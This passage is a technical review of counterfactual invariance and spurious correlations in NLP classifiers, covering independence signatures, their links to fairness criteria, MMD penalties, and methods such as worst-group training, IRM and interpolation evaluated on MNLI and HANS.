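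Holding Y fixed in this case would be a mistake. Among reviews that readers found helpful, a badly written one probably got its votes for some other reason, such as being about a book, and book reviews tend to be favourable. Bad writing is therefore correlated with favourable sentiment within this group, even if the two are unrelated in the data as a whole. A classifier that judged only writing quality would fail the conditional check despite being invariant.

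The theorem also covers the causal graph with selection but no confounding. Selection holds fixed a common effect of Y and Z, which opens a path from the unaffected part through Y to Z. Holding Y fixed blocks that path but opens another through the shared part. If the association is purely spurious, the second path creates no dependence, and the conditional signature applies again. The theorem gives no signature for causal data with both confounding and selection, which is probably common on review websites.

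### A worked example

Suppose a classifier predicts whether a film review has a high rating (Y = 1) or a low one (Y = 0). The genre, Z, is 1 for romantic comedies and 0 for horror films. In the dataset, 80% of the romantic comedy reviews and 20% of the horror reviews have high ratings. In both genres, the classifier outputs 1 for 90% of the high-rated reviews and 10% of the low-rated ones.

This classifier satisfies the conditional signature, because knowing the genre does not help anyone predict its output once they know the rating. Its overall rates of positive output are

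- romantic comedies: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- horror films: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

so it violates the marginal signature by a wide margin. The difference only reflects the fact that the romantic comedies in this dataset have better ratings.

An analyst who mistook this for causal data and insisted on equal rates would do real damage. Let t be the share of high-rated reviews that get a positive output and s the share of low-rated ones. If both are the same for each genre, equal overall rates require

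0.8t + 0.2s = 0.2t + 0.8s

which is true only if t = s. Such a classifier would be as likely to output 1 for a bad review as for a good one. The only other way to equalise the rates is to let t or s differ by genre, for example by rejecting some favourable reviews because they are about romantic comedies. That is the very dependence the analyst wanted to remove. Veitch and colleagues warn that the two signatures are generally incompatible, and that enforcing the wrong one may discard useful information or fail to bring a classifier any closer to invariance.

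### The same conditions in research on fairness

If Z is a characteristic such as race or sex, these conditions already have names. Counterfactual invariance is called *counterfactual fairness*, which *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) introduced. It requires a prediction about a person to be the same as it would have been if that person had belonged to a different group. The marginal signature is *demographic parity*, which requires each group to get positive predictions at the same rate. The conditional signature is *equalized odds*, which requires equal rates only among people with the same true label. The classifier in the film example satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity.

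Researchers had treated these as competing definitions of fairness. Veitch and colleagues suggest that counterfactual fairness could be the basic definition, and that the problem's causal structure would then determine which group measure follows from it. They leave open whether that would be ethically sound.

In a later paper, *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) make the stronger claim that in some settings counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group measure, so passing the group test would be enough to establish it. In one of their settings, a court wants to predict who will commit another crime but has records only of crimes that were reported and prosecuted. They show that if race affects prosecution but not offending, a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies demographic parity.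 When group membership and the label both affect who is in the data, the equivalent measure is equalized odds. When group membership and the input features affect who is in the data, the equivalent measure is calibration, which means that people with the same prediction have the same chance of a positive label in each group.

They tested this on income data, to which they added an artificial group characteristic and each kind of bias. With mismeasured labels, the counterfactually fair predictor had a gap of 0.0005 in demographic parity, compared with 0.09 in equalized odds and 0.82 in calibration. In the other two settings, the measure they expected to be satisfied also had by far the smallest gap. But the researchers had built the predictor to be counterfactually fair, so the results support only the claim that counterfactual fairness implies the group measure, which few people dispute.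 They don't test whether the converse holds.

The step back relies on an assumption called *faithfulness*. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, explain that faithfulness is violated when causal effects cancel exactly and so produce no statistical association. This might be unlikely in nature, but it is much more likely in a classifier trained to show no association with Z, because the training rewards removing the association even when that happens through opposite effects cancelling.

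*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) goes further and argues that any algorithm with demographic parity needs only a trivial modification to be counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) rejects this with a simple counterexample. Suppose a test score follows a bell curve in each of two groups, with different averages and standard deviations. A predictor converts each person's score into the number of standard deviations it lies from their own group's average. Its outputs have the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity.

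Whether the prediction is counterfactually fair depends on where a particular person would have stood in the other group. The prediction would not change if someone well above average in one group would always have been equally far above average in the other, but it often would if the two positions are only loosely correlated. Nobody observes both scores for one person, so no amount of data can determine the correlation. Silva grants that the two notions coincide if one assumes a strong enough causal model, but that result then depends on the assumption.

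It can also be unclear what the counterfactual is. Anthis and Veitch ask what it would mean for a Black defendant to have been White. His parents might have been White, or his grandparents, and the family might have lived in the same neighbourhood or a different one. Fawkes and colleagues add a problem with selection. Some of the men in data on law school applicants might never have applied had they been born female, or in the 1950s might never have gone to college, yet causal models commonly assume they would have looked just like the women who applied. Film reviews have a milder version of this problem, since a horror fan might not have reviewed a romantic comedy.

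### What the signature misses

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that the signatures are necessary but not sufficient for invariance. A signature describes the distribution of outputs over many texts, but invariance has to hold for each text. The data may also lack some values of Z, or the graph may omit a common cause of Z and the text.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show how wide the gap is. With two genres and two possible outputs, the output for a given review can respond to a change of genre in only four ways. The table applies their method to two imaginary classifiers, using the high-rated reviews in the film example.

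| Response to genre | Output if romantic comedy | Output if horror | Share of reviews, classifier A | Share of reviews, classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 1 | 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Always negative | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| Positive only for romantic comedy | 1 | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| Positive only for horror | 0 | 1 | 0% | 10% |

Both classifiers output 1 for 90% of high-rated reviews in each genre, and they are indistinguishable on ordinary data. Classifier A is invariant on these reviews, but classifier B would change its answer on a fifth of them if the genre were different. The changes in one direction cancel those in the other.

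The figure cannot exceed a fifth in this example because the classifier is right so often, but independence alone sets no limit. If the output were positive half the time for each genre, it could change for every review, for none, or for any share in between. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences bounds how often the output changes. They also prove that the invariant models have measure zero among the discrete causal models that satisfy the required independences. This roughly means that a model picked at random from those satisfying the independences would almost certainly not be invariant.

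A passed test establishes a weaker property, *distributional* invariance, which requires only that the distribution of outputs stay the same when Z changes, not that each text keep the same output. Fawkes and Evans show that an independence test is equivalent to this weaker property if the analyst holds fixed a *valid adjustment set*, a group of variables that accounts for all the non-causal association between Z and the output. In the anti-causal graph, the label alone is such a set, and in the causal graph with confounding, the analyst doesn't need to hold anything fixed. The conditional test in the film example would therefore show that changing the genre leaves the share of positive outputs at 90% among high-rated reviews, but not that the same reviews make up the 90%. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025), which measures the invariance of a model that is already trained, also distinguishes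 these versions of the definition.

How much this matters depends on the use. Errors that cancel out may be acceptable when a website reports the average opinion of each film, but they won't be acceptable to someone whose loan application depends on the output.

A failed test is more informative, though still not conclusive. Veitch and colleagues assume that the unaffected part of the text has no association with Z except through the paths in the graph, and they call this assumption a main limitation. For instance, horror fans may be younger than other reviewers and use more slang. Their slang does not depend on which film they are reviewing, so a classifier could use it and still be invariant, but its outputs would vary with genre. The classifier would fail the test despite meeting the definition, and training it to pass would remove more information than necessary.

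*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, uses a comparison much like the conditional signature as a preliminary screen. For a cue associated with a label, it takes the examples that contain the cue but have a different label. It then tests whether the classifier predicts the associated label more often on these examples than when the cue is absent. Only cues that show a significant difference go on to the more demanding stage of generating edited texts. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the screen could miss a cue that pushes the classifier towards the label in some contexts and away from it in others, as with classifier B.

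### Can any useful classifier be invariant?

Fawkes and Evans also prove a result that is more troubling for text. For almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those that use no variable affected by Z. If Z affects every variable, only constant functions are invariant. A review depends on the film's genre, so if the causal model treats the whole review as one variable, the unaffected part described above would be empty, and an invariant classifier would have to give every review the same prediction.

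An output can depend on a quantity that Z affects and still be invariant to Z, but this requires a precise structure. In an example from Fawkes and Evans, changing Z adds exactly 2 to a number, and the output depends only on whether the number is odd or even. If changing Z occasionally added 1 instead, the output would no longer be invariant.

"Almost all" here means almost all ways of setting the probabilities in a model, but the probabilities of real film reviews are not set at random. It seems reasonable to think that a critic who would call a film "a waste of money" would rarely call it "a triumph" just because the genre was different. The theorem concerns exact invariance, however, which even rare exceptions violate. A classifier whose output would change for one review in a million fails the definition but would do no practical harm. The result is a good reason not to describe a text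 classifier as counterfactually invariant without qualification, but it doesn't estimate how close to invariance a classifier can come.

*Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which an independence is enough to guarantee counterfactual invariance. It defines invariance as predictions having the same distribution for every value of Z among cases that share certain observed features, W. If the analyst knows the causal graph and has measured a valid adjustment set, S, this invariance is guaranteed when the prediction is independent of Z and W together, given S. That condition is stricter than independence from Z alone.

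The theorem also requires that, when an affected variable's observed causes are held fixed, different unobserved influences always produce different values. For example, if a measurement is the sum of an effect of Z and an unobserved remainder, the analyst can subtract the effect to recover the remainder, and then calculate the missing version. For a whole review, the condition would mean that the words and the genre together determine everything else that went into the writing, which is hard to believe. To apply the theorem to the two graphs of Veitch and colleagues, Quinzan and colleagues also had to assume that Z and the label have no unobserved common cause, which rules out confounding.

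Even where the conditions hold, they severely restrict what the classifier can use. In the main examples, W includes all the affected inputs to the classifier. A deterministic classifier's inputs determine its output, so the output can be independent of the affected inputs, given S, only if it depends on S alone. This is close to the old rule of using only variables that Z does not affect, which Fawkes and Evans also arrived at. In practice, Quinzan and colleagues penalise dependence instead of forbidding it, and accept some loss of accuracy. They say that counterfactual invariance generally cannot be tested from observational data, and they measure it only where they have simulated or estimated the whole causal model.

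### Deciding which way the arrows point

Because the two signatures conflict, an analyst has to know whether a task is causal or anti-causal before testing anything. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) proposes looking at how the data were produced. The text is the cause if someone produced the label from it, and the label is the cause if someone wrote the text to fit it. Knowing which came first is not enough, because both could have come from a common source.

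By this rule, summarising and grammatical tagging are causal tasks, while predicting an author's characteristics is anti-causal. For other tasks, the classification depends on the dataset. Question answering is anti-causal in SQuAD, where annotators took a passage containing an answer and made up a question for it. It is causal in Natural Questions, where someone typed a question into a search engine and annotators found the answer afterwards. Classifying writers' intentions is anti-causal if the writers stated them before writing, and causal if other people guessed them from the text.

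The causal direction in NLI also depends on how the dataset was made. Veitch and colleagues treat MNLI as anti-causal because the label came before the hypothesis. In datasets where people labelled ready-made pairs of sentences, the text came first. Two NLI datasets with the same format and the same three labels can therefore require incompatible tests, and a researcher who pools them has no single signature to check.

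Jin and colleagues also looked for traces of causal direction in the data itself. They start from the principle that the process producing a cause contains no information about the process that turns it into an effect. Describing the cause and then the effect given the cause should therefore take fewer bits than describing them in the reverse order. They tested this on six sets of translations in which they knew which text was the original, and it held for all except French into English. For texts translated from English into Spanish, the description took 2,080 kilobits in the causal order and 2,427 in the reverse order.

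The principle also predicts when unlabelled text should help. The way texts cluster may reveal something about their labels if the labels cause the texts, but should not if the texts cause the labels. In a survey of published results, adding unlabelled text improved scores by an average of 1.70 points on 50 anti-causal tasks and 0.04 points on 55 causal ones. The pattern reversed for adapting a model to a new source of data, which improved scores by an average of 5.18 points on 22 causal tasks and 1.26 on 11 anti-causal ones. Results varied widely within each group, and Jin and colleagues note that researchers may have put more effort into some tasks than others. The averages support the distinction, but they would not be a reliable way to decide the causal direction of a particular dataset.

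Jin and colleagues recommend recording the causal direction while collecting the data, when it is much easier to do. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) repeats the advice, which suggests that the practice was not yet routine.

Star ratings are the standard anti-causal example, though their causal direction is unclear. A reviewer might decide on a score and then justify it, or might list the good and bad points and work out a score from them. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to distinguish the two using a finding from psychology that quick judgements of an experience depend mostly on its most intense moment and its end. They scored the sentiment of each sentence in a review, then classified the review as text-first if its star rating was closer to the average of all the sentences, or sentiment-first if it was closer to the average of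 the most extreme sentence and the last one.

| Source | Text-first | Sentiment-first |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 56% | 44% |
| Amazon | 54% | 46% |
| App reviews | 39% | 61% |

If these figures are right, review datasets are mixtures, and neither graph describes them as a whole. But the method is indirect, and nobody asked the reviewers how they had decided. One wrong sentence score can also change the result, as one of the paper's own examples shows. A four-star restaurant review ends with the tip to ask for two dipping sauces, because one is not enough. This is praise, but the automatic scorer gave it 1.60 out of 5. The average of all the sentences is therefore about 3.9 and the average of the peak and the end is about 3.1, so the review looks clearly text-first. If the last sentence had scored 4.5, the averages would be about 4.5 and 4.6, and the review would provide almost no evidence either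 way.

A third possibility is that the reviewer's opinion causes both the text and the rating. The rating is then an imperfect measure of that opinion, and it becomes coarser when a dataset reduces it to two labels, as IMDb does. If positive reviews of romantic comedies mostly give nines and those of horror films mostly give sevens, a classifier that responds only to the strength of the praise will be more confident that the romantic comedy reviews are positive. It would fail the conditional test even if changing a film's genre never changed its output.

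## How can an invariant classifier be trained, and when does it do better on new data?

Developers can measure an independence signature in ordinary data, so they can also train a classifier to satisfy it. Veitch and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the training objective. Their method doesn't require counterfactual pairs, and the trained classifier doesn't need the value of Z, the attribute it should ignore, to make predictions.

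### Two penalties

Both signatures require two distributions of outputs to be the same, so the penalty has to measure how far apart they are. Veitch and colleagues use *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). Let a and a′ be outputs for texts drawn at random from one group, and b and b′ outputs for texts from another. Let k be a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

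MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)]

where E is the average over random draws. The MMD is positive if outputs are more similar within the groups than between them. With the bell-shaped similarity measure that Veitch and colleagues chose, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. (The name comes from an equivalent definition, the largest difference between the groups' average values for any function in a certain smooth family.)

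If Y and Z each have two values, the penalties are

marginal = MMD between the outputs for Z = 0 and Z = 1

conditional = MMD between the outputs for Z = 0 and Z = 1 among texts with Y = 0, plus the same among texts with Y = 1

and training minimises

average loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. A very large λ favours a classifier that gives every text the same output, since that always brings the penalty to zero.

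Each penalty suits data where its signature holds. The marginal penalty is for causal data with confounding but no selection. The conditional penalty is for anti-causal data, and for causal data in which selection alone produces a purely spurious link.

For the film classifier in the previous section, the conditional penalty is zero. The classifier gave a positive output for 74% of one genre and 26% of the other, so its squared marginal MMD is proportional to (0.74 − 0.26)², or about 0.23. The marginal penalty would therefore push training away from a classifier that already satisfies the right condition.

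Veitch and colleagues say that any technique for enforcing the independence could replace MMD. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) proposes one alternative, a single measure that, under certain conditions, is zero exactly when the conditional independence holds.

### When the best invariant classifier stays the best

Suppose the reviews in a dataset are split evenly between two labels, and Z matches the label in 30% of the reviews. A classifier that outputs 1 − Z is right 70% of the time. On a new website where Z matches the label in 80% of reviews, it is right 20% of the time. A classifier that always gives the same label is right 50% of the time on both.

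Veitch and colleagues consider changes between data sources that are *causally compatible*, meaning that they have the same causal graph and the same proportion of each label. The sources may differ in the distribution of the common cause, for example if books are rare in the training data and common on the new site. They may also differ in the selection rule, for example if the training data includes only films with many reviews. The label proportions have to stay fixed because changing them affects the loss of any classifier, even without a spurious cue.

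Now take the invariant classifier with the lowest expected loss on the training source. According to their Theorem 4.2, it also has the lowest loss of any invariant classifier on every causally compatible source. The loss must be squared error or the negative log probability described earlier, and one of these conditions must hold:

- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, there is no confounding, and the association between the label and Z is purely spurious.
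- The text causes the label, there is no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the common cause raises or lowers the label by an amount that doesn't depend on the text.

The proof is easiest to follow for the first condition. An invariant classifier can use only the part of the text that Z doesn't affect, so the best one outputs the probability of each label given that part. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on how common each label is and on how the unaffected part is distributed among texts with each label. Causal compatibility keeps the label frequencies the same. A new common cause or selection rule can change the distribution of the unaffected part only through the label, so the distribution within each label also stays the same.

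The third condition has an extra assumption because a common cause can change how the text affects the label. If book buyers give every review two more votes than clothes buyers, good writing has the same effect on votes in both groups. But if book buyers reward long reviews and clothes buyers reward short ones, the relation between length and votes depends on the mix of customers, and the relation in one mix can't be learned from data on another. The assumption also fits poorly when the label is just "helpful" or "unhelpful", since a common cause can't add 20 percentage points to a probability that is already 90%.

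Theorem 4.2 applies to exactly invariant classifiers, and the penalties cannot guarantee exact invariance. Fawkes and Evans showed that a classifier can satisfy the independence and still change its answer on many individual texts. For anti-causal data, though, accuracy can stay stable without exact invariance. If a classifier's outputs for high-rated reviews have the same distribution in every genre, changing the mix of genres does not change that distribution, as long as people on the new site write about each genre in the same way. Classifier B in the previous section would change its answer on a fifth of high-rated reviews if their genre were different, but it would still be right about 90% of them whatever the mix of genres.

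### Is it the best choice in the worst case?

Theorem 4.2 compares invariant classifiers only with each other. A classifier that uses Z might still do better, and on the training source it usually will. Theorem 4.4 addresses this by considering each classifier's highest loss across all causally compatible sources. The best invariant classifier is not always the best by this standard, because it has to ignore the part of the text that is linked to both the label and Z, even when that part is useful in every source.

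Veitch and colleagues prove this with a small example that is easy to adapt to film reviews. Suppose the only informative word is "hilarious", which appears in every favourable review of a comedy and nowhere else. The word depends on genre, so an invariant classifier can't use it and has to give every review the same output. A classifier that answers "positive" when it sees "hilarious" and "negative" otherwise is right about all the unfavourable reviews and the favourable reviews of comedies. If half the reviews on each website are favourable, its accuracy is 50% plus the share of all reviews that are favourable reviews of comedies. The invariant classifier's accuracy is 50%, so the other classifier does at least as well on every website.

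Invariance is optimal in the worst case if three conditions hold. First, one of the conditions for Theorem 4.2 must be met. Second, the association must be purely spurious, so that words like "hilarious" add no information about the label beyond what the unaffected part of the text and Z provide. Third, every value of Z in the data must occur with at least two labels, a condition known as *overlap*. Under these conditions, any classifier that gains from Z on one source loses on another, because a selection rule can keep mostly the examples that the classifier gets wrong. Without overlap, such examples might not exist. For instance, if every horror review were negative, no selection rule could make "horror" misleading.

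### Tests on product reviews

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties by fine-tuning BERT with each one at a range of strengths. They first added an artificial cue to Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. A random coin flip, Z, decided which suffix they attached to very common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" in some reviews and "theyyyyy" in others. The label was whether the review had a high star rating, and they selected reviews so that Z matched the label 30% of the time. Swapping the suffixes produced an exact counterfactual version of every test review.

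Predicting star ratings is an anti-causal task, so the conditional penalty should be the right one. With it, swapping the suffix changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels, with little loss of accuracy. With the marginal penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, reached only at strengths that damaged accuracy. The conditional penalty's result is encouraging because the penalty acts on distributions, which doesn't guarantee that individual predictions will be stable. But this is about the easiest case possible, since the suffix has no connection to the meaning of the text.

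In the next experiment, the attribute to ignore was sentiment, with star rating as a proxy. BERT had to predict whether readers found a review helpful in the causal task, and whether the product had a "Clothing" tag (boots, for example, usually don't) in the anti-causal task. The reviews were real, but the researchers controlled the spurious association between sentiment and the label. For the first task, they required different numbers of votes for favourable and unfavourable reviews to count as "helpful". For the second, they selected a subset of reviews with the association they wanted.

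To approximate a change of sentiment, they replaced positive adjectives with randomly chosen negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made BERT's predicted probabilities less sensitive to these swaps in both tasks. The marginal penalty made them more sensitive in the anti-causal task, so choosing the wrong penalty can be worse than using none. The swaps are a crude test because a review with its adjectives reversed may still describe a refund or a broken zip, and a classifier that responds to those details would still pass.

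The researchers also built test sets in which the match between sentiment and the label ranged from 30%, as in training, to much higher. The accuracy of ordinary BERT fell steeply as the match increased. In the causal task, it was worse than chance when the match reached 80%, much like the classifier that outputs 1 − Z. Models with a strong matching penalty lost some accuracy on data like the training data but did much better on the shifted sets. Theorem 4.2 predicts this result for causally compatible test sets, which the researchers had built by design. However, two real websites will rarely have exactly the same proportion of each label and differ only in one association.

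### Negation in MNLI

In MNLI, negation words are a naturally occurring cue. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divided the dataset's sentence pairs into six groups, by label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation word. It measured a model by its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest of its accuracies on the six groups. The table combines the group sizes from *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) with the accuracies for ordinary training from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

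| Correct label | Negation word in hypothesis | Training pairs | Accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Yes | 11,158 | 94.5% |
| Contradiction | No | 57,498 | 77.0% |
| Entailment | Yes | 1,521 | 80.4% |
| Entailment | No | 67,376 | 86.1% |
| Neutral | Yes | 1,992 | 67.9% |
| Neutral | No | 66,630 | 81.8% |

About 76% of the hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions. The model does very well on these contradictions and worst on neutral pairs with a negation word.

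MNLI is also anti-causal. Veitch and colleagues found, as expected, that the conditional penalty greatly improved BERT's worst-group accuracy but slightly reduced its overall accuracy, and that the marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, BERT gave every pair the same label, so its worst-group accuracy was zero.

The penalty may be unreliable when groups are small. Veitch and colleagues estimated it separately for each batch of 1,024 training examples, and such a batch would contain only about eight entailed hypotheses with a negation word. Worst-group accuracy is also indirect evidence of invariance. A direct test would need a second version of each hypothesis with the negation removed and the label unchanged, but deleting "not" usually changes the label.

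### What the penalties discard and where they don't apply

Any invariant classifier has to give up useful words such as "hilarious". Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties can discard more than invariance requires, as with the slang of horror fans in the previous section.

They also say that it isn't obvious how to extend the method to more complicated outputs, such as answers to questions. One difficulty is that the conditional penalty requires texts that have the same label but different values of Z, so that it can compare them. Film reviews have two labels and thousands of examples of each, but almost every question has its own answer, so there are usually no such texts.

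In addition, someone has to identify the cue and record it for every training text. Other methods of discouraging shortcuts require different information.

| Method | Basic idea | What the developer must know about the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal or conditional penalty | Make the outputs independent of the cue | Its value for every training text, and the causal structure |
| Worst-group training | Reduce the loss of whichever group is doing worst | Its value for every training text |
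| Training twice | Give more weight to examples that a first model gets wrong | Its value for a smaller validation set |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Look for features that work in the same way in every source | Which sources differ in how strongly it predicts the label |
| Interpolation training | Blend typical examples with exceptions that have the same label | Nothing directly, but a weak model's mistakes must reveal the exceptions |

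### Giving rare groups more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which a small group contributes very little. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise the loss of the worst group,

max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the sum covers the n_g training examples in group g. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it increases the weights of groups with high losses, then adjusts the model using the new weights.

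This made almost no difference when the model was trained for a long time. Its worst-group accuracy on MNLI was 99.0% on the training data but 66.4% on the test data, where ordinary training reached 65.7%. A large network can memorise its training examples, and once it fits all of them, no group has a high loss left to reduce. When the researchers stopped training early, worst-group accuracy on the test data rose to 77.7%. Average accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 82.8% for ordinary training stopped early.

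Early stopping did not improve ordinary training, whose worst-group accuracy remained at 66.0%. In the word-overlap experiments described earlier, BERT needed longer training to learn from rare counterexamples, probably because ordinary training gives those examples so little weight that the model learns them late. Worst-group training emphasises them from the start, so the greater risk is that the model memorises them.

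A simpler approach is to sample every group equally often. On MNLI this gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% that ordinary training reached in the same comparison. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal sampling overemphasised the rare groups at the expense of others. The table of groups supports this, because a group's size is a poor predictor of the model's accuracy on it. Entailed pairs with negation form the smallest group, but the model is more accurate on them than on the 57,498 contradictions without negation. Equal sampling still draws each of those entailed pairs about 44 times as often as a pair from the largest group.

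Checking a hypothesis for "not" is easy, but for other cues someone has to label the groups by hand. *Just Train Twice* reduces this work by training a first model briefly, then training a second model with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. The first model should learn the shortcut and fail where the shortcut fails. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 72.6%, about half the improvement that worst-group training gives, while average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%.

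The first model's mistakes were an imprecise way to find the worst group in MNLI. They included 67.1% of the group's examples, but those examples made up only 2.2% of all the mistakes, compared with 1.0% of the training data. The second model's training therefore gave extra weight mostly to examples that were difficult for other reasons.

The method also requires more knowledge of the cue than it first appears to. Liu and colleagues chose how long to train and how much extra weight to apply by checking worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% on a dataset of bird photographs and from 81.1% to 40.6% on one of celebrity faces.

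Researchers still use the MNLI groups to compare methods. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests a newer technique on them, still with BERT.

### Comparing several sources

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features from which the same classifier gives the best predictions in every source, or *environment*. In its practical form, it minimises

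Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)² ]

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e and w multiplies the classifier's outputs. The slope is zero if making the outputs slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment. Suppose a cue is right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. A classifier that trusts it 80% of the time is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, so both slopes are nonzero and the penalty discourages using the cue.

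Dranker, He and Belinkov, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (2021), tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on increasingly realistic NLI data. In a toy version, each sentence was a single letter, and an extra letter indicated the correct label in most training examples but the wrong label in every test example. They then added marker words to SNLI that matched the label in 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other.

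For real cues, they trained a model on the cue alone, such as one given only the hypothesis. They used its predictions to sort the data into examples where the cue was helpful, misleading or uninformative, then mixed these groups to create two environments. The developer therefore needs a model of the cue, which is almost as demanding as labelling the cue.

| Test data, with the cue misleading | Ordinary training | IRM |
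|---|---|---|
| Single letters | 0% | 100% |
| SNLI with planted markers | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| SNLI, cues in the hypothesis | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| MNLI, word overlap (F1 score) | 62.7 | 64.1 |

The advantage nearly disappears as the data becomes more realistic. The 1.4-point difference in the last row is smaller than the standard deviation between IRM training runs, which was 3.9 points. IRM also lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 91.4% on the SNLI examples where the cue was helpful. It did no better than ordinary training on SNLI examples with edited premises, and it did worse on HANS.

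This is partly because ordinary training was not as bad as the theory assumes. In the toy version, the researchers added enough errors to the labels to make the cue more reliable than the real rule. In SNLI, however, a model trained without the planted markers scored about 90%, while the markers were right only 80% of the time on average, so even ordinary training encouraged the model to use the sentences. Annotators also agreed less about the labels of examples with misleading cues, so those examples may be harder in themselves. IRM worked best when the cue was common and strong and training data was plentiful. With less data, some runs scored close to chance. Dranker and colleagues note that a developer could at least spot these failures on ordinary validation data.

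### Blending in the exceptions

A more recent method changes the network's internal representation of typical examples. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first train a small, weak model and treat the examples it gets wrong as exceptions to the shortcut. While training the main model, they replace the representation of each typical example with

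(1 − m) × its own representation + m × that of an exception with the same label

where m is a random number between 0 and 0.5. A contradiction containing "not", for instance, might be blended with a contradiction that has no negation word. The label stays correct, but the trace of "not" becomes weaker and so less useful for predicting it.

With BERT trained on MNLI, this raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 75.6%, compared with 72.5% for worst-group training. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI data barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.6%. The method also helped larger models, raising the accuracy of T5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS. These models are small by 2026 standards, and the tasks are the same English classification tasks that earlier methods used.

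Korakakis and colleagues also measured how easily a separate program could recover cues from the trained models' representations. Several earlier methods made word overlap easier to recover than ordinary training did, with scores of up to 4.5 compared with 2.9. This suggests that those methods changed how the model used the cue without removing it. Interpolation scored 2.7, but the scores for both interpolation and ordinary training varied by about 0.3 between runs. Interpolation therefore seems to have avoided strengthening the cue, but there is little evidence that it removed it.

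Korakakis and colleagues report that interpolation did better than ordinary training when some labels were wrong. After they added errors to 5% of the labels, accuracy on ordinary MNLI data was 64.8% with interpolation and 41.8% with ordinary training. This is unexpected because interpolation uses a weak model's mistakes to find exceptions, and a mislabelled example also looks like an exception. The fall from 84.9% to 41.8% with ordinary training is also surprisingly large for so few errors, so this result in particular needs replication.

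Another way to avoid labelling cues by hand is to have a language model suggest them. *UNMASK* gives the language model training examples without their labels and asks it for surface patterns that are not logically necessary for the task. The language model writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method then checks which patterns the classifier relies on, uses these programs to sort the training data into groups, and retrains only the classifier's last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group.

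This improved accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 percentage points. On a dataset of toxic comments, it matched the worst-group accuracy of 70.1% that the same retraining achieved with hand-labelled groups. On film reviews, it found no pattern that the classifier relied on, and retraining with the unused patterns didn't help. The method removes the manual labelling, but it relies on prompting the language model to choose patterns that shouldn't matter to the task, a judgement the analyst would otherwise make.

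## Which correlations should a model ignore?

Every method in the previous section requires a person or program to decide which cues are spurious. Some decisions are easy, since hardly anyone thinks that "cat" should count as evidence of a contradiction. "Not" is harder because it is one of the best-known annotation artifacts in NLI but also often determines whether one sentence contradicts another. Four papers from 2021 and 2022 set out different ways to decide, and they disagree about words like "not".

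### The case against every single-word correlation

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They argue that in a language understanding task, any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. They call a task a *competency problem* if no word carries information about the label on its own. With two labels, this means that

P(y | word) = 1/2 for every word

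The word "amazing" is associated with favourable film reviews because reviewers use it more often as sincere praise than in negated or sarcastic sentences. A competent reader knows that it can appear in all of these ways, and so reads the rest of the sentence before deciding what the reviewer thought. A model that relies on the association has learned about reviewers' habits rather than how words combine to form a meaning. Gardner and colleagues accept that such a model may be useful to someone who only wants to classify reviews accurately, but they object to treating its score as a measure of language understanding.

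Real datasets don't meet this condition, and Gardner and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Imagine a person who collects reviews from a perfectly balanced source, where half of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive. Whenever the person comes across a negative review with "amazing" in it, they throw it away with probability r and draw another. All the positive reviews with the word survive, but only a share 1 − r of the negative ones do, so in the finished dataset

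P(positive | "amazing") = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r)

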